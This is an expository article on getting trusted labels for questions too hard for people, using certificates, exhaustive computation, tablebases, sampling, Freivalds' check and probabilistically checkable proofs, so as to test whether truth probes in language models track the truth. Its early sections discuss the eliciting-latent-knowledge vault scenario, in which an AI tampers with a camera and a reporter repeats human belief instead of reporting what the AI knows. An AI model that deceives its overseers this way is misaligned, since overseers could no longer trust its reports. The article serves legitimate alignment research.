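# Interactive proofs, spot checks and costly computation as sources of trusted labels for questions people cannot answer

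## What is a verifiable question, and why would anyone want more of them?

A question is verifiable if some procedure can establish whether a proposed answer is correct without relying on trust in whoever proposed it. Usually, the answer comes with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Many questions have no such certificate, but since the 1980s complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have found ways to verify answers to some of them too.

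AI researchers want verifiable questions because they need trusted labels to find out which internal signal of a model tracks the truth. A trusted label is an answer they know to be right, up to a stated chance of error, without relying on the model under study. Ideally, they would have such labels for questions too hard for people to answer. Short certificates supply some, and more could come from running a large computation after posing the question, checking a long computation at random places, or questioning an untrusted prover.

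### Knowledge that overseers cannot check

Language models learn first from text people wrote and then, in most cases, from people's ratings. Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may output errors the raters cannot detect. The problem is worse when the model can judge answers better than the raters can. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), human annotators got about 60% of the test questions right, while a pretrained model reached 80% once the researchers found a way to bring out its ability. The model was less accurate when prompted with the annotators' labels.

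Elicitation means getting a model to reveal what it represents as true, rather than what training taught it to say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its standard form with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast picture would still show a diamond, but the predictor could hardly have got it right unless its computation somewhere took account of the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on cases simple enough for people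 to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters fit that training data. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Wherever people are right, the two give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them. After tampering that people cannot detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

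Researchers can also bypass the model's answers and read its internals with a truth probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They feed the model a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record the list of numbers h at one layer, at the last token of the statement; in their main model, with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. They subtract the average μ over the training statements and compute

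p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The result p is the probe's probability that the statement is true. Training on labelled statements sets the weights w, and the direction of w in activation space is the "truth direction".

The ambiguity in the vault example also affects probes. A probe trained on statements about Paris receives the same labels whether the direction it finds represents truth or what people would believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that existing probes likely capture an overlap between the two, since pretraining consists largely of imitating human text. The direction could also represent what the surrounding text suggests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this possibility in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took pairs of solutions to school maths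 problems, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random.

The difficulty remains even when a method trains without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that is trained, without labels, to find a direction along which a statement and its negation receive confident, opposite values. Truth has this property, but so does human belief, and so can agreement with a character in the prompt. The method also does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) needed a labelled set to settle that in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

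### What a few labels could settle

Suppose researchers have a shortlist of signals that all score perfectly on easy questions but disagree on a hard one. A trusted label for the hard question then counts against every signal that gets it wrong. Real signals are noisy, so one label isn't enough, but researchers don't need many. A signal that does no better than a coin toss on hard questions has less than one chance in a thousand of matching ten labels in a row. Distinguishing a signal that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes about forty labels, assuming the two err independently and a gap of two standard errors is enough. These small numbers apply only when researchers already have the shortlist. Fitting a new probe with thousands of weights takes far more data than choosing between three finished ones.

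Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would help, but doubt that they would be enough in the worst case. Training on cases where people would be fooled but the true answer is available by some other route would give the direct translator an advantage. However, each better source of labels defeats one simulator and leaves room for another that imitates the better source. If a human operator plans the tampering in secret and labels the result, a reporter that simulates a more thorough human observer would still match the labels. If AI assistants teach the operator new science, so would a reporter that simulates the best-informed human. With mechanical checks, the analogous worry is a signal that tracks what the checking procedure would accept and stops matching the truth where the procedure no longer applies.

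Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume that the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, and that the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than answering honestly. The theorem attaches no probability to this outcome. The indifference assumption also fits probes only loosely, because a search for a single direction in the activations favours whatever is simplest to read off. Trusted labels on hard questions are one way to test whether truth is simpler to read off than a simulation of the evaluator.

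### Certificates and what they leave out

The textbook example of a certificate is a satisfying assignment. Take three variables a, b and c, each either true or false, and impose three conditions:

- a or b
- not-a or c
- not-b or not-c

All three conditions hold when a is true, b is false and c is true, as a reader can confirm in seconds. A formula with 300 variables and a thousand conditions has 2^300 possible assignments, about 2 × 10^90, and nobody can try them all. But checking one proposed assignment takes only a thousand small steps.

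The prover supplies the assignment, may be very powerful and need not be honest. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party who decides whether to accept. In NP-style checking, the verifier reads one certificate, with no conversation and no randomness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. The soundness error is the largest chance that a dishonest prover gets a false claim accepted. Checking satisfying assignments has perfect completeness and zero soundness error. Checks that use randomness have a soundness error above zero, but repetition shrinks it. If a dishonest prover passes one round with probability one half, it passes twenty independent rounds with probability less than one in a million.

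Small changes to the question can make its answer hard to check. The formula above has exactly two satisfying assignments, the one just given and its mirror image (a false, b true, c false). A prover who lists both has shown that there are at least two. To confirm that there is no third, someone has to check the other six combinations, and with 300 variables there would be far too many to check. If we add the conditions "not-a or b" and "a or c", both assignments fail. The claim is then that no satisfying assignment exists, so the prover has no assignment to offer as proof.

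Another example is the claim that White can win from a given chess position against every defence. One winning line doesn't prove this, because Black may play differently. A full proof needs a reply to every Black move at every turn. If Black has thirty legal moves at each of twenty turns, the proof contains about 3.5 × 10^29 lines of play. A computer can check the claim that a certain program prints 7 after a trillion steps by running the program. At a billion steps a second, this takes under twenty minutes, while a person checking one step a second would need about 32,000 years. But a trillion takes only thirteen digits to write, and each extra zero makes the run ten times longer, so a short question can soon require more computation than any machine can do.

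Complexity theorists sort such questions into classes according to how the cost grows with the length of the question:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a program can check that quickly.
- coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such a certificate, as with "Does every assignment break a condition?", where one satisfying assignment proves the "no".
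- Counting problems (the class #P) ask how many valid certificates there are.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes; whether White can force a win within a set number of moves is a question of this type.
- NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate, but one that may be exponentially long, so that merely reading it is out of the question.

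Much about these classes remains unproved, including whether PSPACE is larger than P. Saying that a type of question has no short certificate therefore means that nobody knows a format that works for every case, and that most theorists expect none exists. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, some unsatisfiable formulas have a contradiction that fits on one line. Anyone who collects labels will therefore have to look at the particular questions as well as their class.

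NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers, which is a problem for truth probes. A prover's failure to produce a satisfying assignment doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a collection of formulas labelled by certificate contains only satisfiable ones. Researchers can add false statements by writing "this formula is unsatisfiable" under the same formulas, but then a probe can predict the label from the word "unsatisfiable" alone. Some questions avoid this problem, such as whether a number has a factor below a given bound, because the complete factorisation proves the answer either way. For other questions, a balanced data set needs a way to certify "no" answers too.

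### Four requirements for a useful label

Researchers have to know how likely a label is to be wrong, but the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent (one that performs optimally under any change in its environment) ends up simulating the evaluator. Human mistakes tend to be learnable. Mistakes from a verifier's random choices are much less learnable, and they can be very rare. Among 10,000 labels, each with a soundness error of one in a million, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 0.01. The stated soundness error does not cover bugs in the checking program, which would produce regular errors.

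The model's internal computation must also plausibly contain the answer. A random formula with 300 variables probably fails this condition. If every signal scores at chance on such formulas, we still don't know which signals would track the truth when the model does contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob, so they had good reason to think the models still contained the right answer when they gave a wrong one. For ordinary models the evidence has to be indirect, such as accuracy well above chance on similar questions when nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A method can also fail in the opposite way, by giving confident scores to statements that have no clear right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value statements and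 looked for methods that gave confident scores on the maths and middling ones on the politics, but no technique they tested did this reliably well.

Some of the questions must be ones where the rival signals, what the text suggests and what people believe, disagree with the truth. There is a control for the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone and found them close to chance on most of the common true/false data sets. Human belief is harder to separate out. People have no opinion about a huge formula, so a human simulator would presumably stay near 50%, which makes it easy to distinguish from a signal that is confident and right. That test is fairly easy, and a harder one uses questions that people would confidently get wrong, such as a false claim presented with a persuasive argument.

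Finally, the questions must resemble the uncheckable ones closely enough for the chosen signal to carry over. Overseers want to ask whether a plan would disable the cameras, but the labels concern formulas, games and programs. Poulis and colleagues found that carry-over can fail even between much more similar questions, when they moved probes from simple facts about cities to counting those cities. This requirement conflicts with the demand for a known error, because certainty is easiest to get in mathematics. Ernest Davis described the same problem in a comment under *The NP genie*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog. He doubted that the Ark of the Covenant worked as an example, because a certificate must be easy to verify and it is unclear how anyone could confirm that a dug-up Ark was the real one.

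## What does an expensive computation run after the question settle?

A long computation can supply a trusted label without a short certificate, provided that some program is certain to find the answer and researchers have enough computing power to run it. They first draw a question, such as a chess position or a program with its input, at random from a large set. They ask the model the question and store its answer, its activations or both. They then run the program that finds the answer and use its output as the label. Exhaustive search also supplies the "no" answers that a balanced data set needs. For example, if a program tries every assignment for a formula and none works, the formula is unsatisfiable.

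If nobody computes the answer until after the model responds, the answer cannot be in the training data, and no human labeller can have passed it on. People may still have an opinion about the question, though, and a human simulator can copy that opinion.

Drawing questions at random from a large enough set gives much the same protection, even if someone computed the answers earlier. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small networks on an arithmetic task with about 300 million random odd numbers below 10^12, then tested them on 100,000 new ones. There are 5 × 10^11 odd numbers in that range, so only about 60 of the test numbers are likely to have appeared in training.

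### Exact answers from tables and long programs

The largest stores of exact answers to hard questions are probably chess endgame tablebases, which record the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. Programs build them by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from checkmate:

1. List all the positions and mark each checkmate as a loss for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent.
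3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures and promotions lead to positions in other tables, so the program needs those tables first. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers as whole games that researchers have solved by enumerating the relevant positions.

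Tables already exist for all chess positions with up to seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from a free chess site in February 2026, describes a partial table for eight pieces. It covers the about 5 × 10^14 positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way, and its files take up 63 TiB. These positions make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

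Strong players have misjudged some of these positions. Petrosian and Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that White could have won. In a game between Leko and Beliavsky in 2000, the usual rule predicts a draw because Black's bishop is on the right colour of square, but White had a win. Such exceptions can show whether a signal tracks expert opinion or the truth. The published examples may be in the training data, but a program could search the tables for new positions where the rule fails.

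Even an exact label depends on the wording of the question. Tournament players can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the eight-piece tables don't account for this rule, so some of their wins would be draws in a tournament. Shortcuts can also introduce errors. To build the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs 175 other eight-piece tables, because a pawn can promote to any of four pieces. If the program includes only promotions to a queen, it needs only eight other tables, but according to Lichess it gets some positions wrong.

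Chess engines search ahead from a single position and score what they find. They can handle any number of pieces, but their scores can change as the search goes deeper. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position that the engine Stockfish scored at −637 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) at search depth 12, an advantage of more than six pawns for Black. At depth 18, Stockfish found that Black could force mate in eight moves. Two of the six language models tested had given scores at the level of a forced mate, which looked like errors against the depth-12 label but agreed with the depth-18 one.

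*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses the deepest stored Stockfish score as the correct answer. This is reasonable for measuring chess skill, but engine scores are not trusted labels in the sense used here, because nobody can state the chance that a deeper search would change them. A forced mate can become a trusted label if a second program confirms it by trying every defence.

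The output of a long deterministic program is also a mathematical fact, but only about the steps that were run. A program that has run for a trillion steps without stopping may stop at the next one. Similarly, checking a conjecture up to some bound does not prove it for all numbers. The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise triple it, add one and halve the result. As Charton and Narayanan note, it holds for all numbers up to 2^71, but it remains unproved.

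### What 1,000 labels cost

On 7 October 2026, Holori's *AWS c8gb.medium Price*, a page that tracks cloud prices, listed a machine with one virtual processor at $0.0592 an hour. If that processor counts as one core and each label takes one core-hour, 1,000 labels cost $59.20, or $118.40 if everything is run twice as a check. These figures would roughly double on machines where a virtual processor is only half a core, and a three-year commitment would cut them by more than half.

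The table below shows how much more an exhaustive search can cover when it runs longer. It assumes that one core tests 10 million assignments a second, which is a rough guess.

| Time per label on one core | Core-hours for 1,000 labels | Price | Variables in an exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 | $1 | 29 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | $59 | 35 |
| 1 day | 24,000 | $1,421 | 39 |
| 1 year | 8.76 million | $518,592 | 48 |

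Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of assignments, so doubling the computing time lets an exhaustive search handle only one more variable. Going from an hour to a year per label multiplies the time by 8,760 and adds 13 variables. Good solvers can handle much larger formulas because they rule out many assignments at once. But on hard families of formulas, their running time also grows exponentially, so each doubling of the time adds only a fixed number of variables.

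A tablebase takes a lot of computation to build, and one extra piece multiplies the number of positions by almost 100, but afterwards each label takes only a table lookup. For simulations, *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark built on 12 physics simulators, reports that computation grows quadratically or cubically with resolution, so doubling the resolution requires four or eight times as much computation.

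For short programs, computing the label may take less time than getting the model's answer. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that language models were between 10,000 and 350,000 times slower than ordinary programs on the same formal-language tasks.

All these figures assume researchers run the program themselves. If they hire someone else to run it, they need a way to check the run without repeating it, or to settle disputes when two workers report different outputs.

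### Simulations and samples

A simulation computes what follows from a set of equations and starting values. Suppose it predicts that a steel beam reaches 412 degrees. The run establishes that this program, with these settings, produced that number. Whether the number matches the equations' solution depends on the resolution, which researchers usually test by refining the grid until the answer stops changing. Finding out whether a real beam would reach 412 degrees requires measurements of real beams, which more computing cannot replace.

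*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) offers some evidence that skill in a simulator carries over to other physics problems. Its simulator generates questions about pulleys, collisions, springs and rotation. Across models, accuracy on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. However, olympiad answers assume the same idealised mechanics as the simulator, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to real pulleys.

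There is no gap between simulation and world when the question is about the simulated world itself. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), 11 language models ran experiments in simulated worlds with altered physics and then predicted how objects would move. The strongest models passed only about half of the worlds and consistently failed those where they had to discover something hidden, such as an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

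*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in invented worlds such as one where force equals mass times velocity. The models did better on the direction of an effect than on its size, so researchers who want labels for questions that models can answer should probably ask whether a quantity rises or falls. Invented physics also contradicts what people believe about the real world, which helps separate truth from human belief. But a probe that succeeds on these questions may be tracking what follows from the rules in the prompt rather than truth.

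Sampling is useful when the full computation is too long but random parts of it are representative. Suppose the question is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula with 300 variables. A program draws n random assignments and finds that a share p of them work. The usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

or about ±0.4 percentage points for n = 70,000 and p near one half.

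For a trusted label, researchers need a much smaller chance of error than 5%. They can answer "more than half" when the sample share is at least 51%, "less than half" when it is at most 49%, and discard the question otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of a wrong label is then at most

exp(−2nε²), where ε = 0.01 is the margin.

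With 70,000 samples this comes to exp(−14), or less than one in a million. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples. The bound assumes independent samples, so a faulty random number generator would invalidate it.

Sampling is of little use for rare events. If exactly one of the 2^300 assignments satisfies the formula, 70,000 random draws will almost certainly miss it and give the same result as they would for an unsatisfiable formula.

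The result also depends on what researchers sample from. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) set the weights of a small network by hand to play the chess ending of king and rook against king. The network checkmated one defender from 61.79% of positions. An exhaustive check against every possible defence, over 175,168 positions, lowered the figure to 8.66%. Even a very large sample of games against the first defender would not have revealed the difference.

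### Rounding, chaos and repeat runs

Computers usually store fractions to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a sum between several cores may add the parts in a different order on each run and print a slightly different total.

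The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can also affect the output. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), a benchmark that asks language models to predict the output of code, includes 200 items based on C++ programs whose output varies with the compiler, the language version or the optimisation level. For such programs, the question "What does this code print?" has a single right answer only if it specifies those settings.

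Small differences matter most in chaotic systems, where they grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles an error on average. Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, so after just over fifty steps the rounding error is as large as the number. Two correct computers that round differently can then give opposite answers to whether the hundredth value is above one half.

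Other questions about the same system have stable answers. Over a long run, about a fifth of the values are above 0.9 from almost any starting point, and the order of rounding hardly affects this share. Researchers can therefore often keep a chaotic system and ask about an average instead of a single value.

Repeat runs expose most of these problems if the researchers vary the right thing. An identical rerun reveals programs whose result depends on the timing of parallel tasks. A rerun with another compiler or more digits reveals rounding errors, and one with the starting values changed in the twelfth digit reveals chaos. If the yes-or-no answer stays the same in all of these runs, the label is probably sound, though they would not catch a bug in the program. A second program by a different author partly guards against that. Whole numbers avoid rounding altogether, which is one reason to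 prefer board games and formulas.

### Between too easy and unpredictable

Some expensive computations fail the requirement that the model plausibly contains the answer. An extreme case is to apply a cryptographic hash function, a program designed to scramble its input, a trillion times and ask whether the last digit of the result is odd. The label is exact, but presumably no model can predict it better than chance.

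Questions can also be too easy. If the computation is short, people can do it too, so human belief and truth agree. And if the model carries out the calculation itself, a probe may find where it stores the results of calculations, which could differ from how it represents a judgement. The useful questions involve computations that are too long for the model to carry out internally but have regularities that let the model predict the result.

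As ordinary programs run longer, their exact outputs soon fall outside this window. Lyu and colleagues tested how well 21 language models, the newest from January 2025, could predict what programs output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 96% of the short Python programs when it reasoned step by step. But on the set of time-consuming algorithms, even the best models struggled to get a single answer right once a program needed more than a second of processor time. Today's models can probably follow longer programs, but a second of processor time is roughly a billion steps, far more than any model could write out one by one.

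Even much shorter computations can be hard for a model that has to answer at once. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) trained networks on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at each step according to a rule about their neighbours, with a random rule and a random starting row. The networks predicted one step ahead almost perfectly, but predicting several steps ahead was harder. A design that could use more computation on each input improved the results.

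Charton and Narayanan's networks learned to use regularities. Their task was the "long Collatz step", which starts from an odd number, applies the tripling rule until the result is even, and then halves until it is odd again. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%, depending on the number base of the inputs. A person can do this calculation on paper, so it belongs at the easy end of the window.

The network that used base 11 was right 37% of the time overall, but at least 96% of the time on numbers with certain binary endings and less than 1% of the time on the rest. In more than 90% of failures, the networks did the arithmetic correctly but repeated one of the two operations the wrong number of times. Because an average can combine near-perfect accuracy on some groups of questions with near-zero accuracy on others, researchers should look for such groups before they blame a probe for its errors.

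Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it will run forever. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,328 C programs from a software verification contest and asked whether each one halts on every input. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on the programs that halt and 0.97 on those that don't, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When it correctly answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an infinite loop that a checking tool could verify, and it succeeded only 41% of the time.

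The model was therefore often right but unable to supply the certificate, which is when other sources of labels are attractive. The contest's programs and answers are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely, partly because renaming the variables and functions made no difference.

For models that reason in text, when researchers record the activations also matters. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed for the final answer while a model was still reasoning. On tasks such as counting digits, the probes found the precise answer only one step before the end, though they sometimes found coarse signals of it earlier. Researchers would capture the calculated result if they recorded at the end, but at most a rough guess if they recorded before the reasoning began.

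Chess networks that choose a move without searching ahead avoid this difficulty and are perhaps the best example of a model inside the window. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, train one output of its network to predict how often a search visited each move and another to predict the result of the game. The network thus learns to anticipate a long computation from its regularities. Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that a network with 270 million parameters could play at grandmaster level this way.

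General language models are weaker at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess. These two models probably can't correctly answer most chess questions that are too hard for people.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a system that resembles the vault example. They connected a Leela network, which plays at a near-superhuman level without search, to a language model with 3 billion parameters. They first kept both networks fixed and trained only the connection and some new word embeddings on questions about the board whose answers a program could check. Further training taught the system to explain its moves, and its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

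In this system, the Leela network serves as the predictor and the language model as the reporter. The study measured playing strength, puzzle solving and the quality of the explanations, but not whether the language model reports what the chess network represents. Researchers could use tablebases to help test this. They could select positions that most strong players would call a draw but the tables show to be a win, keep those that the Leela network forecasts correctly, and see whether the language model calls them draws or wins.

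## Can random spot checks certify a long computation?

Random spot checks can certify a long computation, but only if the prover first rewrites the record of its steps so that a single error spreads to almost every part of the record.

A quick check is most valuable when repeating the computation is impractical. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone could add up its length. Other researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter trip exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one computer. Someone who doubted the proof could repeat the whole computation or look for a check that takes far less computing.

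### Why sampling the steps fails

Suppose the prover hands over a complete log, with the state of the machine after every step. The verifier can check any single step by applying the program's rule to the state before it and comparing the result with the state after it. If a share p of the steps is wrong, k random checks find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 300 this is 95%, however long the log is.

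But a dishonest prover can reach a wrong answer with a single error. It can run the program correctly up to some step, change one digit there, and continue correctly from the changed state. A log of a million steps then contains one wrong step and a wrong answer. In the Swedish case, wrongly ruling out a single group of routes could have hidden a shorter trip. A thousand random checks of the million-step log would find the wrong step with probability 0.1%. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to check 950,000 different steps.

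Sampling does work on a collection of labels, because one wrong label doesn't corrupt the others. Suppose an outside firm computes 10,000 labels and the researchers rerun 300 of them at random, using 3% of the original computation. If more than 1% of the labels were wrong, the researchers would have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. This limits the number of wrong labels but doesn't certify any individual label. A firm that wanted to mislead the researchers could also put its few errors on the questions where the rival signals disagree.

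### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some calculations have enough structure for a random test to catch a single error. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, describes a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the school method takes n³ multiplications. A verifier who receives a claimed product C can check it like this:

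1. Pick a random number r and form the column x = (r, r², …, rⁿ).
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x and accept if this gives the same column as step 2.

The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the second row is (46, 49). The verifier draws r = 2, so x = (2, 4). Multiplying B by x gives (34, 46), and multiplying A by that gives (126, 286). Multiplying the claimed product by x gives (126, 288), so the verifier rejects the claim.

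The check misses the error when r = 0 or r = 3, because the two results differ by 3r − r², which is zero at those values. If the verifier draws r at random from 0 to 100 and does all arithmetic modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101), the false claim passes with probability 2/101, or about 2%. In general, at most n values of r miss an error, so for n = 10,000 and a prime near 10^18 the soundness error is about one in 10^14. The prover must not learn r before handing over C, because a prover who expects r = 3 can submit the false product above.

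The test suits neural networks, which spend most of their computation on matrix products. Applying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix to 1,000 tokens takes about 17 billion multiplications, while checking the result takes about 25 million. The verifier can recompute the simpler operations between the products if the prover hands over all the intermediate results. The network has to use whole numbers, because rounding would make honestly computed results fail the test. The check establishes only what the network outputs for a given input, so researchers would still need a reason to believe the output is true before using it as a trusted label.

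Faster matrix multiplication methods would narrow the gap between computing a product and checking it. Wang gives the best known running time as roughly n^2.37. OpenAI claimed on 24 November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Even if it is, checking is still faster for large matrices, because it takes only n² time.

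### Why one error can spread everywhere

Freivalds' check relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. This is because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a similar bound for several variables, where two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, and |F| is the number of values each variable can take.

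In Wang's introductory example, Alice and Bob each hold a string of a million bits and want to know whether their strings are identical. Each treats the bits as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree one million, with arithmetic modulo a prime just above 10^12. Alice sends Bob a random point and the value of her polynomial there, about 80 bits in all. If the strings differ anywhere, Bob's polynomial has the same value there with a probability of at most one in a million.

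A prover can use the same fact to encode a log. Suppose the log consists of the numbers 2, 3 and 6. The polynomial x² + 2 takes these values at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the prover writes down its values at further points too. If the middle entry of the log changes from 3 to 4, the polynomial through the three points becomes 2x + 2:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 38 |
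| 2x + 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Modulo 101, the two encodings agree only at x = 0 and x = 2, so changing one of the three entries changed 99 of the 101 encoded values.

### Checking the steps through the encoding

A wrong log also has a valid encoding, so the verifier needs a way to test whether the encoded steps follow the program. Take a program that squares a number a million times, modulo a prime just above 8 million. Let n be the number of steps, and let T be the polynomial of degree at most n whose values at 0, 1, …, n are the successive states. Every step is correct exactly when

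E(x) = T(x + 1) − T(x)²

is zero at x = 0, 1, …, n − 1. This in turn holds exactly when E is a multiple of Z(x) = x(x − 1)…(x − n + 1). The prover therefore supplies a second polynomial Q, of degree at most n, and claims that E(x) = Z(x)·Q(x). It writes down the values of T and Q at all 8 million or so points. The verifier then picks a random point z, reads T(z), T(z + 1) and Q(z), and checks the equation there.

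If even one step is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials whatever Q is. Their degree is at most 2n, so they agree at no more than 2 million of the 8 million points. A random check therefore misses the error with probability at most one quarter. Twenty checks all miss it with probability less than one in a trillion, and the verifier reads only 60 numbers. Real systems extend the equation to cover the input and output, and they choose the points so that Z is quick to compute.

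This argument assumes that the prover wrote down the values of low-degree polynomials, and a dishonest prover could write down anything. The verifier can test for this by having the prover repeatedly halve the degree. Any polynomial f splits into its even and odd powers:

f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²).

The verifier sends a random number α, and the prover writes down the values of g + αh, which has about half the degree of f. About twenty halvings reduce a polynomial of degree one million to a constant. At each stage the verifier reads f(x) and f(−x) for a few random x, calculates what the next list should contain at x², and compares that with the actual entry. If the original list was far from every low-degree polynomial, some comparison will very probably fail.

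A list with only a few wrong entries can still pass. This does little harm, because any two low-degree polynomials differ at so many points that the list can be close to only one of them. Complexity theorists call this kind of procedure a spot-checker. It reads a few random positions, always accepts a correct object, and usually rejects one that is far from every correct object.

The equations describe a translation of the program into polynomials. If the translation has a mistake, the prover can give a valid proof of the wrong claim.

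### The PCP theorem

The PCP theorem (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof") says how far such checks can go. Researchers proved it in the early 1990s. For every problem in NP, there is a verifier that runs in polynomial time and, on a question of length n, tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits of a written proof. O(log n) means at most a constant times log n, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with n. The verifier has two properties:

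- If the answer is "yes", there is a proof that it accepts with probability 1.
- If the answer is "no", it rejects every proof with probability at least 1/2.

Conversely, every problem with such a verifier is in NP, so the result is written NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]. Because the verifier uses only O(log n) random bits, it can choose between only polynomially many positions, so the proof needs only polynomial length. Repeating the check reduces the soundness error, as with other random checks.

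The theorem adds little in practice for satisfying assignments, which are already easy to check, but it helps more with long deterministic runs. A complete log proves the output whatever it is, so the log of an exhaustive search can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed that a verifier can check a suitably encoded run in time that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the run's length. A prover still has to carry out the run and write the proof.

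### Holding the prover to one proof

All these checks assume that the prover fixes the proof before learning which positions the verifier will read. If the prover could make up each value on request, it could invent three numbers that satisfy the equation at any z.

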